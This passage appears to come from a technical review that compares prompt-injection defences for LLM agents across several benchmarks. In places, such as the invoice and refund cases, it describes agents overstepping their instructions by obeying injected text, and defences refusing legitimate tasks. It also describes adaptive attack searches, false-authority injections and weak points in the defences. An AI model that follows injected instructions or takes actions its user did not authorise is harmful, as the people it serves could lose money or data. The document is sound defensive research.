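The one-time password shows why the designs fail in different ways. In this example, a user asks the agent to buy a desk lamp, and the shop requires a password from the inbox at checkout. The steps below follow the published rules, not a recorded run.

The tool filter chose its tools based on a request to buy a lamp, so it probably left out the email tools. Li, Wen and colleagues found that when the filter failed, it had usually blocked tools that looked unnecessary at the start but were needed in later steps.

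CaMeL's planner could have written a branch for the password, as in the billing program, if it had expected the shop to ask for one. It would also have had to foresee the shop's next request. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute CaMeL's zero to its static program, and they got the same result with all 12 models, from GPT-4o-mini to Claude Sonnet 4.5. They don't test a planner with instructions like NOVA's, which make it write fallbacks for predictable obstacles. A password request at checkout is at least as predictable as a cookie notice, so the zero may overstate how badly branching plans would do.

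With GPT-4o, Progent completed none of the shopping tasks, even though, unlike CaMeL, it can change its policy when the shop's message arrives. These tasks, which average 9.3 steps with 39 tools, were the hardest for it. The model that writes the policy has to choose permissions from a large set of tools, and Li, Wen and colleagues found that its errors build up over a long task until the policy blocks almost every useful tool. That fits the earlier finding that most of Progent's updates tighten the policy.

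DRIFT lets the agent open the inbox, but submitting the password is an unplanned step that its judging model has to approve. Li, Wen and colleagues attribute DRIFT's losses to its dependence on the first plan. They don't separate the losses caused by the judge's refusals, by calls that fail the argument checklist, and by the memory filter removing instructions by mistake.

### Newer models change the ranking

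The appendix of the AgentDyn paper adds eight models. Four of the newer ones appear below, and CaMeL scored zero with each of them:

| Agent model | Undefended ASR | Utility under attack, undefended | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.37% | 64.76% | 17.63% | 17.17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.96% | 50.04% | 14.98% | 6.12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87% | 70.74% | 14.46% | 27.19% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 11.65% | 54.17% | 26.35% | 22.44% |

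DRIFT has a clear lead over Progent with GPT-4o, but among the other models it keeps that lead only with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without attacks, DRIFT completed one of the 60 tasks with GPT-5.1, while the undefended agent completed 37. This may be because a newer model writes a stricter checklist or refuses more unplanned calls when it acts as the judge, but that is a guess.

The defences also had far fewer successful attacks to stop. Without a defence, 5 of 560 attempted attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded. DRIFT reduced this to 1, but the number of benign tasks completed fell from 43 to 17 (both counts calculated from the paper's percentages). For most users, that is a bad trade on these attacks. It would look better against an attacker who succeeded more often.

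### How far to trust these results

All the main AgentDyn results use one fixed attack template, which Li, Wen and colleagues took from AgentDojo. They expect that developers have trained newer models to resist it, so they concentrate on GPT-4o and other older models in the main text. A low undefended attack rate in the table above is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The benign utility figures are unaffected because they involve no attack.

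A second choice affects the designs that rely on the user. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation when a task took an unexpected turn, such as a request for a one-time password, and this lowered their scores. The experimenters therefore told every agent to finish its task without asking. This makes the runs comparable, but it means DRIFT can't consult the user about a doubtful call and Progent can't ask the user to approve an expansion. With an attentive user, both might complete more tasks. AgentDyn doesn't count completed tasks together with the interruptions they took, as Kolluri and colleagues do.

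Some of the helpful instructions are also hard to tell from an attack. In one, a friend's email suggests entering the address of the user's shopping account on a discount site. In another, a friend sends a username and password and asks the user to buy a light bulb with that account. Many people would want an agent to stop and check before doing either. AgentDyn scores this as a failed task, so part of the measured loss may be reasonable behaviour.

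The benchmark and DRIFT share three authors, Hao Li, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, so an independent run is useful. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a newer open model. With GPT-4o-mini, the results were close to the original ones. The agent completed 27 of the 60 tasks without a defence, compared with 28 in the original. It completed 9 with DRIFT instead of 11, 3 with Progent instead of 4, and again none with CaMeL.

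A broken installation is unlikely to explain CaMeL's zero, because with each model CaMeL completed 13 of 28 separate cases in the Munich run. Those cases are probably the benchmark's 28 attacker goals posed as ordinary requests.

With Qwen3.5, the undefended agent completed 41 tasks and DRIFT completed none, so DRIFT did no better than the fixed plan. Progent completed 4, but attackers succeeded in 510 of the 560 cases against it, compared with 180 against the undefended agent. A permission check shouldn't nearly triple the number of successful attacks, so the increase more likely comes from a fault in the set-up or in how the software counted successes. Until someone explains the increase, Progent's attack figure is poor evidence about the defence.

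The Munich run also tested ActGuard. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 24 or 26 tasks, depending on a setting, and attacks succeeded in no more than 2.5% of cases. Both results are close to those its designers reported. Its utility under attack was lower, at about 25% compared with the 47.5% they had measured. ActGuard still completed far more tasks than the fixed plan with GPT-4o-mini, but like DRIFT it lost most of that advantage with Qwen3.5, completing only 6 or 8.

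### Designs that keep most of the utility

Some later defences on AgentDyn don't restrict the plan at all. StepGuard is a small model that reads the user's request, the history of the task (including tool results) and the proposed call, and decides whether the call is safe. Zheng and colleagues tested it with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent:

| Defence | AgentDojo: benign utility / ASR | AgentDyn: benign utility / ASR |
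|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% / 25.1% | 73.3% / 21.2% |
| StepGuard | 90.7% / 1.2% | 66.7% / 9.3% |

On AgentDyn, StepGuard kept 91% of the undefended utility, but 44% of the attacks that had succeeded without a defense still got through (both calculated from the table). On AgentDojo, only about 5% did. Tasks that need replanning mainly reduced security for StepGuard and utility for DRIFT and Progent. One plausible reason is that when the right next action depends on outside text, a guard can no longer tell from the user's request which calls are out of place.

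Training the agent's own model gives a similar result. Meta SecAlign 70B is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to follow the user rather than instructions in data, and it uses no fixed plan or extra checks. Li, Wen and colleagues measured a benign utility of 55.0% and an ASR of 9.0% for it, and they consider it the most practical of the defences they tested. Smaller models complete far fewer tasks. The 8-billion-parameter version completed only 5%, and *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports 10% for another trained model of that size.

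The Munich group's own system came closest to blocking attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. It searches for better versions of the harness, the program around the model that controls what the model sees, which tools it may call and how the software checks them. In each round, one model analyzes the records of earlier runs and another rewrites the program. Versions that complete too few tasks aren't used as starting points for later ones. With GPT-4o-mini, the best balanced version completed 28 of the 60 tasks, one more than the agent it started from, and cut successful attacks from 282 to 17. With Qwen3.5, it completed 39 tasks instead of 41 and cut successful attacks from 180 to 5.

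These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The search scored its candidates on AgentDyn, so the winning program may be tuned to those 60 tasks. The run with Qwen3.5 used a new model but the same tasks, so it doesn't rule this out.

### Information-flow designs and the remaining gaps

Neither AgentDyn run includes Fides or PRUDENTIA, although they have some of the strongest guarantees among designs that can replan. Their published rules suggest mixed results. Fides should handle the one-time password task easily if the shop's message counts as trusted, because the planner can read that message, fetch the email and pass the password on without seeing the email's text. A list of errands in a friend's email would cause the same trouble as the AgentDojo banking tasks that tell the agent to follow a file. Because AgentDyn instructs the agent never to ask the user, Fides would fail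 such tasks, and PRUDENTIA could not request the endorsement it relies on.

The nearest recent evidence comes from *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Just before each call runs, its system checks where the arguments came from and whether the user's request authorises the call's effects, rather than fixing a plan in advance. Across eight benchmarks and three model families, it had the lowest ASR in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14, and it lost at most three percentage points of utility on full benchmarks. However, in the tested version, the request check can restore a call that the origin check has blocked. The formal guarantee covers only a stricter version that does not allow this.

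The table below lists the comparisons that include a fixed plan. The AgentDojo column comes from Li and colleagues' DRIFT tests, the GPT-4o column from Li, Wen and colleagues, and the last two numerical columns from Wang and colleagues in Munich. A blank means the comparison did not include that design.

| Design | AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini: utility under attack / ASR | AgentDyn, GPT-4o: benign utility / ASR | AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini: benign utility / ASR | AgentDyn, Qwen3.5: benign utility / ASR | Other tests |
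|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.3% / 30.7% | 53.3% / 37.8% | 45.0% / 50.4% | 68.3% / 32.1% | |
| CaMeL (fixed plan) | 35.4% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | AgentDojo, by its designers |
| Branching plans with NOVA | | | | | OSWorld |
| Kaer | | | | | Cintra |
| Typed answers (Jacob and colleagues) | | | | | Shopping, scheduling and bug-fixing agents |
| Fides | | | | | AgentDojo with other models |
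| PRUDENTIA | | | | | AgentDojo with other models, WASP |
| Progent | 45.6% / 9.4% | 6.7% / 1.7% | 5.0% / 11.8% | 6.7% / 91.1% (doubtful) | ASB |
| DRIFT | 50.9% / 1.4% | 30.0% / 0.8% | 15.0% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | ASB |
| PlanGuard | | | | | InjecAgent |
| ActGuard | | | 40.0–43.3% / 1.8–2.5% | 10.0–13.3% / 0.0% | AgentDojo and AgentDyn, by its designers |
| StepGuard | | | | | AgentDojo and AgentDyn with Qwen3.6 |

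## Do the hybrids hold when the attacker adapts?

A low ASR against the fixed template in AgentDojo and AgentDyn is weak evidence that a defence is sound. A filter may recognise the template's phrasing, and an attacker who saw the template fail would try something else. With no defence, the template succeeded in only 0.3% of *AutoDojo*'s cases against Claude Haiku 4.5, so almost any defence tested on that model would look strong against the template.

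*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against attackers who knew every detail of each defence and had ample computing power. They searched for attacks using gradients from the model's internals, reinforcement learning, other language models and human testers. Dongol counts twelve recent defences that these attacks bypassed, and *AutoDojo* reports success rates above 90% against most of them. All of these defences relied on prompting, training or filtering. None restricted the agent's tools or plan, so the result leaves open whether the hybrids hold.

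### Searching for an attack that works

*AutoDojo* tests that question with a weaker but more realistic attacker. The attacker can write to one place the agent will read, such as a hotel review, and wants the agent to take one particular action. The attacker doesn't know the user's request or which defence is running, and can see only how often an attack succeeds. For example, someone trying to redirect payments can count the payments that arrive.

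For each target, a program searches for an effective text:

1. It scores some existing attacks, including the fixed template, by planting each one and counting how many user tasks it compromises.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the ranked list and guesses what kind of defence is active and why some attempts failed.
3. The model writes one new text by revising a successful attempt, combining two, or trying a new approach.
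4. The program plants the new text, scores it and adds it to the list.

The search repeats steps 2 to 4 six times and returns the best new text. If *C* is the set of user tasks that read the same document, the score of a text *x* is

*S*(*x*) = the number of tasks *c* in *C* in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal after reading *x*

The same text therefore has to work on users who ask for different things.

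The experiments cover ten defences. Reminder and Spotlighting add warnings or markers around outside text. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI are small classifiers that remove suspicious sentences, and DataFilter is a language model that does the same. Progent, DRIFT, CaMeL and ROPE restrict the agent's actions. ROPE lets the agent choose its own calls but blocks a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, if its value comes from untrusted content.

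These are the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, on 57 tasks and 389 attack cases from AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel areas:

| Defence | Benign utility | ASR, fixed template | ASR, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Reminder | 68.4% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
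| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

The problem is clearest with PIGuard. It stopped every attack that used the template, but 109 of the 389 adapted attacks succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill that the attacker had changed into an ordinary-looking invoice payable to the attacker. PIGuard detected nothing that resembled an instruction and passed the bill on, and the agent paid it.

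The paper's summary chart covers five defences that kept ASR low against the template attack. When the attack adapted, ASR rose for all of them except Progent. In the full results, CaMeL and ROPE also held up against the adaptive attack.

For some defences, mostly weak ones, the adapted attack did worse than the template. The search had to return a new text even if an old one worked better, and weakly defended agents often obey blunt commands anyway. A real attacker would use whichever text succeeded more often, so the higher of the two success rates is the fairer measure. The rates come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

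### Did Progent's rule updater hold?

Xiang and colleagues predicted that attackers could target the model that updates Progent's policy, because it reads raw tool results. *AutoDojo* ran Progent with updates switched on and GPT-4o writing and revising the policy, so the attack reached this model. The paper does not report whether Progent was set to accept or refuse changes that added permissions, although Shi and colleagues' guarantee depends on that setting.

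In this configuration, Progent completed 36 of 57 tasks, compared with 38 for the undefended agent, and 30 adapted attacks succeeded, against 32 with the template (counts calculated from the percentages). Progent therefore held without losing much utility. The ASR also fell slightly with GPT-5.4-mini, but rose with the other three models, from 1.5% to 3.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2.8% to 4.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from zero to 0.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

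On AgentDyn, Progent's ASR with GPT-4o-mini fell from 15.2% to 12.7% under the adapted attack, but the agent completed only 6.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence. With so few tasks completed, the lower ASR is poor evidence that the updater resists attack.

The results don't support the prediction of Xiang and colleagues, but they are a weak test of it. The attacker did not know that a second model, the updater, was rewriting the rules, and so could not tailor text to it. To succeed, a single text had to get the updater to allow a call and the agent to make it. Another experiment in the paper suggests that it is hard for one text to do two such things. When the search received PIGuard's internal scores, the ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, because the new texts were better at passing the filter but worse at persuading the agent.

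To save money, *AutoDojo* also ran its attack search against a cheaper updater than the one in the final test. It acknowledges that attacks developed against the final updater might do better.

### Two estimates for DRIFT

DRIFT reports its own tests of two adaptive attacks meant to deceive the isolator, the model that removes injected instructions from tool results. The ASR rose from 1.35% to 2.05% with one attack and to 1.97% with the other, and the paper concludes that the isolator is hard to deceive.

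In *AutoDojo*, DRIFT's ASR rose from 2.6% to 6.4% with GPT-4o-mini (from 10 successful attacks to 25). It also at least doubled with each of the other four models, reaching 9.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On AgentDyn, it rose from 3.6% to 7.7% with GPT-4o-mini.

The two tests differ in their baselines as well as their attacks, partly because *AutoDojo* left out AgentDojo's workspace tasks, so the absolute rates are not directly comparable. However, the relative increase was about 50% in the designers' tests and about 150% here (calculated from the figures above). A search can find weaknesses that the designers did not think of when they wrote a single fixed attack.

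The higher figure is not an upper limit. At least one earlier adaptive method beat the new search against DRIFT when *AutoDojo* ran both with the same number of attempts. This happened with no other defence. Two of DRIFT's designers, Ning Zhang and Chaowei Xiao, co-wrote *AutoDojo*, so the paper is unlikely to be biased against DRIFT.

### When the user leaves the action open

*AutoDojo* also sorts the user's tasks by how much the request leaves to outside text:

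- In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new home address to put on their account.
- In a parameter-open task, the user names the action but the details are elsewhere. Paying the bill in a certain file is an example, because the file gives the amount and the recipient.
- In an action-open task, the user leaves the action itself to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

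This table gives the ASR of the adapted attack for each class, with GPT-4o-mini. Each cell lists action-open, parameter-open and fully specified tasks in that order:

| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% / 60.5% / 32.3% | 81.6% / 69.4% / 26.1% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% / 31.1% / 17.3% | 26.3% / 15.7% / 5.5% |
| Progent | 8.3% / 10.1% / 3.1% | 15.8% / 14.2% / 7.9% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% / 8.0% / 3.9% | 14.0% / 8.5% / 1.8% |
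| ROPE | 8.3% / 4.6% / 3.1% | 3.5% / 3.6% / 1.2% |

Without a defence, attacks succeeded two to three times as often when the user left the action open as when the request specified everything. The gap remained with PIGuard, because an injection in an action-open task can look like ordinary data instead of an instruction.

According to the paper, the designs that restrict actions are exceptions to this pattern. In AgentDojo tests, Progent and DRIFT often permit only reading tools for action-open tasks, so an injected payment fails however the attacker phrases it. But the agent also can't make a payment the user wanted.

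The AgentDyn figures weaken this claim for DRIFT, whose ASR was nearly eight times as high on action-open tasks as on fully specified ones. AgentDyn has 114 action-open attack cases in these areas, while AgentDojo has only 24. Progent also had one bad result on AgentDojo, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the adapted attack succeeded in 5 of the 24 action-open cases, compared with 1 for the template. The sample is tiny, but an attack on the rule updater would be expected to work on action-open tasks, because the request gives the updater almost nothing to compare a new permission with.

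### A harmful request that looks like the task

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions precisely. If an attacker edits the notices to add a payment, an agent that follows them carries out both the user's request and the attack. A filter that looks for instructions cannot separate the request from the attack. Both attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' Randori agent were of this kind.

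Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this limit applies to every defence. They describe an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The problem is whether the approval is real, and their informal argument generalises from this:

1. Some fact would make the harmful action appropriate, such as an approval, a company policy or a message from the user.
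2. An attacker can claim that fact falsely.
3. An agent without independent evidence cannot tell the false claim from a true one.
4. A rule that rejects all such claims also blocks the legitimate requests that depend on them.

Even an agent that identifies the sender correctly may misjudge whether an action serves the user. An email may say that an important client will leave unless the agent confirms a meeting, and the agent may have no way to check. Any fixed policy therefore lets some attacks through or blocks some legitimate work.

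The third step is the weakest, because agents can sometimes get independent evidence. If the company records approvals in a system that outsiders can't edit, the agent can look them up. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian recommend better ways to verify such claims. Their argument also does not establish how often the conflict arises, so a defence may rarely have to choose.

They do show that attacks of this type work on current models. When they searched for texts that changed how an email assistant understood the situation, the attack success rate was 96.7%, compared with under 1% for fixed attacks on the same assistant. They also found that in up to 65% of cases, agents wrongly extended permission for one request to another in the same message.

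Training a model to ignore instructions in data can even make this worse. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested Meta SecAlign 70B, a model trained this way that Li, Wen and colleagues considered the most practical defence on AgentDyn. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, each of which invited an automatic reply. SecAlign replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed prior authorisation and 85.1% of those that did not, while the Llama model it was built from replied to 54.0% and 49.8%. These figures measure how often the agent overstepped its instructions, and the replies themselves were harmless acknowledgements.

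### When the user says whose word counts

Some of these cases become easier if the request states which source settles the question. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines indirect prompt injection as planted text that tries to influence a decision its author has no authority over, whether or not the text contains an instruction.

Zhang and colleagues describe a case of what they call task tampering, in which a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and says that the order record determines the refund. The refund should be $899.99 according to the record, but the buyer claims $1,074.99 in the evidence. The agent was going to issue a refund anyway, so the attack changes only the amount. If the user had asked only why the buyer wanted a refund, a false answer from the buyer would count as misinformation rather than injection, since the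 buyer is the right person to ask.

Their benchmark has 90 such cases and 1,433 attacks, across office work, software maintenance and marketplace disputes. For each case, they wrote several attacks with the same harmful result but different justifications. One attack might tell the agent what refund to issue, while another falsely states that the authorised amount is higher. The results below are averages over five models:

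| Defence | Benign utility | ASR, all attacks | ASR, attacks that state a goal | ASR, attacks that state a false fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 17.0% | 15.0% | 18.6% |
| DRIFT, isolator only | 98.0% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 12.1% |
| DRIFT, full | 88.9% | 7.0% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
| Progent | 74.9% | 15.4% | 12.4% | 18.1% |
| ARGUS | 78.9% | 9.8% | 8.1% | 12.3% |
| CaMeL | 13.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

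ARGUS, which the other comparisons do not include, allows a tool call that changes something only if the user's request or content that appears normal supports it.

DRIFT's isolator removed most attacks that told the agent what to do but missed far more of those that stated a false fact. Adding DRIFT's plan and argument checks did not lower the ASR, and it reduced benign utility by nine percentage points. Progent barely reduced the ASR but lowered benign utility by 20 points.

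The agents' tool calls explain these results. In a sample of runs with GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, agents attempted 57 harmful calls under full DRIFT, which blocked 3, and 116 under Progent, which blocked 8 (totals calculated from the paper's counts). All 11 blocks came from checks on a call's arguments. Checks on the choice of tool blocked none, because the harmful calls used tools that the task needed.

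CaMeL had by far the lowest attack success rate because Zhang and colleagues wrote policies that accept amounts, recipients and similar arguments only from trusted fields. But it completed only about one in seven tasks when there was no attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. The agent could then take the refund amount from the order record but not from the buyer's evidence. This depends on someone specifying who has authority over what. The requests in this benchmark include that information, but everyday requests usually don't.

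### Small changes to a correct action

Unlike most attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn, those in *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stay close to the user's request. In one task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify, which is 50. The attack either changes the amount to 51, which counts as a harmful change, or moves the payment by a day, which counts as an incorrect one.

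They gave each attack type three attempts per case against models with no runtime defence. Each cell shows the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded, for fixed, incorrect and harmful targets in that order:

| Agent model | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 1.6% / 21.5% / 5.2% | 6.3% / 31.6% / 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% / 32.4% / 5.7% | 2.1% / 32.0% / 14.7% |
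| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% / 7.5% / 2.8% | 0.0% / 16.5% / 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% / 32.2% / 8.3% | 1.0% / 43.4% / 10.4% |

Models that almost never followed the fixed attacks often accepted a small change to an otherwise correct action. Claude Opus 5 resisted every fixed attack on AgentDyn but made an incorrect change in about one in six cases.

Two features of the test exaggerate the gap. The model that wrote the attacks had access to the correct next action, which a real attacker would have to guess. The experimenters also counted a near-target attack as successful once the agent made the specified call, while the fixed attacks had to pass AgentDojo's check on the resulting state. Many of the incorrect changes, such as a payment that goes out a day late, would also do little damage.

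Gong and colleagues did not test any hybrid, but the hybrids' published rules suggest how some would respond to the Spotify attack, which places the attacker's text in the description of a bank transfer. Fides would show its planner the amounts, which come from the bank, and hide the descriptions, so the planner could find the amount, 50, without seeing the attack. DRIFT's planning model can't put the amount on its checklist, because the request doesn't state it, so the defence would depend on the isolator.

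### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

If no agent can avoid all influence from outside text, a designer needs a standard that accepts some influence. Dongol proposes relative security, which compares the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent has the same plan and the same monitor (the software that allows or denies each tool call), but its model never obeys anything in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if an injection can make it reveal only secrets that the reference agent could also reveal.

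More precisely, two runs leak a pair of secrets (σ₁, σ₂) if the attacker supplies the same text in both, the user's secrets are σ₁ in one and σ₂ in the other, and the attacker sees different results. Write leak_A(σ₁, σ₂) if the real agent has such a pair of runs, and leak_R(σ₁, σ₂) if the reference has one from matching starting conditions. The standard is:

leak_A(σ₁, σ₂) ⇒ leak_R(σ₁, σ₂), for all σ₁ and σ₂

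Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injected instruction makes the agent send the calendar, it still passes, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar by asking for a meeting. If the injection also makes it send a password-reset code, the agent fails, because no meeting request would make the reference send that.

Dongol gives a machine-checked proof that an agent with any fixed plan passes if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The proof covers every model behaviour in which each injection is a single call and the timing of the model's obedience is fixed in advance. The withdrawal resembles the loss of authority in Fides but is stricter, because Fides still allows some calls afterwards.

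The same method shows precisely why it helps to approve exact actions. If Alice approves "the next email", an injected instruction can use up that approval by sending her private data, and the monitor then refuses her own reply. If she approves the exact text of the reply, an attacker who sees only the messages learns nothing extra. An attacker who can also measure their timing may still learn whether the private data is identical to the reply.

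Agents that replan are difficult to assess because it is hard to find a reference plan to compare them with. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no such plan. Agents whose plans contain branches and loops qualify. Kaer might too, if its planner responded consistently enough for its repairs to count as one large branching plan. This is an unproved inference from Kaer's design.

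Progent and DRIFT have no obvious reference, because the agent's next call depends on how the model interprets the text it has read. One option would be to compare the agent with a copy that reads the same page without the attacker's passage (a suggestion, not part of Dongol's framework). That works for the planted email instruction in the billing case, but not when the attacker has replaced the new address, because removing the attacker's text also removes the address the agent needs.

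Action-open tasks, such as doing what an email asks, create a different problem. A reference that never obeys outside text fails the user's task. If its plan says to carry out whatever the email requests, an attacker's email can make the reference do the same harmful things as the real agent, which then passes no matter how much it discloses.

The standard also covers only leaks of information, so it doesn't rule out an injection that makes an agent pay the attacker without revealing a secret. It considers which secrets an attacker can tell apart but not how much one attempt reveals. If the plan lets an attacker test one guess at a secret per run, an injection that reveals the whole secret at once still passes. This is a serious weakness for an agent that limits the number of replans to keep the attacker's influence small.

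### Rules and judgement under pressure

How well the designs hold up against adaptive attacks depends on what the attacker has to defeat. PIGuard, DataFilter and DRIFT's isolator each rely on a model that reads the attacker's text and decides whether it is dangerous. *AutoDojo* points out that a developer could train such a model on the new attacks, but the attacker could then run the search again against each improved version.

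CaMeL's policy checks and ROPE look at where a value came from, not for signs of an attack in the text, and a value's origin stays the same however the attacker rewrites the text. Adaptive attacks hardly changed CaMeL's ASR with any of the five models. With GPT-5.4-mini, it was 1.8% before and after adaptation, and all of the successful attacks were in the travel area. This may be because some attacks there only change which hotel the agent recommends, which no rule about tool calls would cover.

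Progent shows that software enforcement alone is not enough. Its software applies the rules exactly, but a model writes them, and in the task-tampering tests those rules allowed most of the harmful calls. If a rule doesn't limit the amount in a call, an attacker who knows this can change the amount without breaking the rule.

Judgement is still useful because it can reduce attacks without stopping much legitimate work. DRIFT's isolator on its own cut task tampering from 17.0% to 6.6% without reducing utility, while CaMeL's rules cut it to 1.3% but stopped most of the work. The isolator is the better choice for an agent that sorts newsletters, but an agent that relies on it when sending payments would expose its user to an attacker who can keep trying until an attack succeeds.

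ROPE's results suggest that rules need not reduce task completion so much. On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, it completed 43.3% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent, and the ASR was 2.1% with the template attack and 2.9% with the adapted one. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the drop in task completion was larger, from 36.7% to 25.0%. ROPE lets the agent replan freely and restricts only where sensitive values come from, so it avoids the main drawback of a fixed plan. However, four of its designers also co-wrote the *AutoDojo* paper, and the task-tampering tests did not include ROPE. In 38 of the 90 cases in those tests, the harm lies in text that the agent writes, such as an email, rather than in a value that a rule could check.
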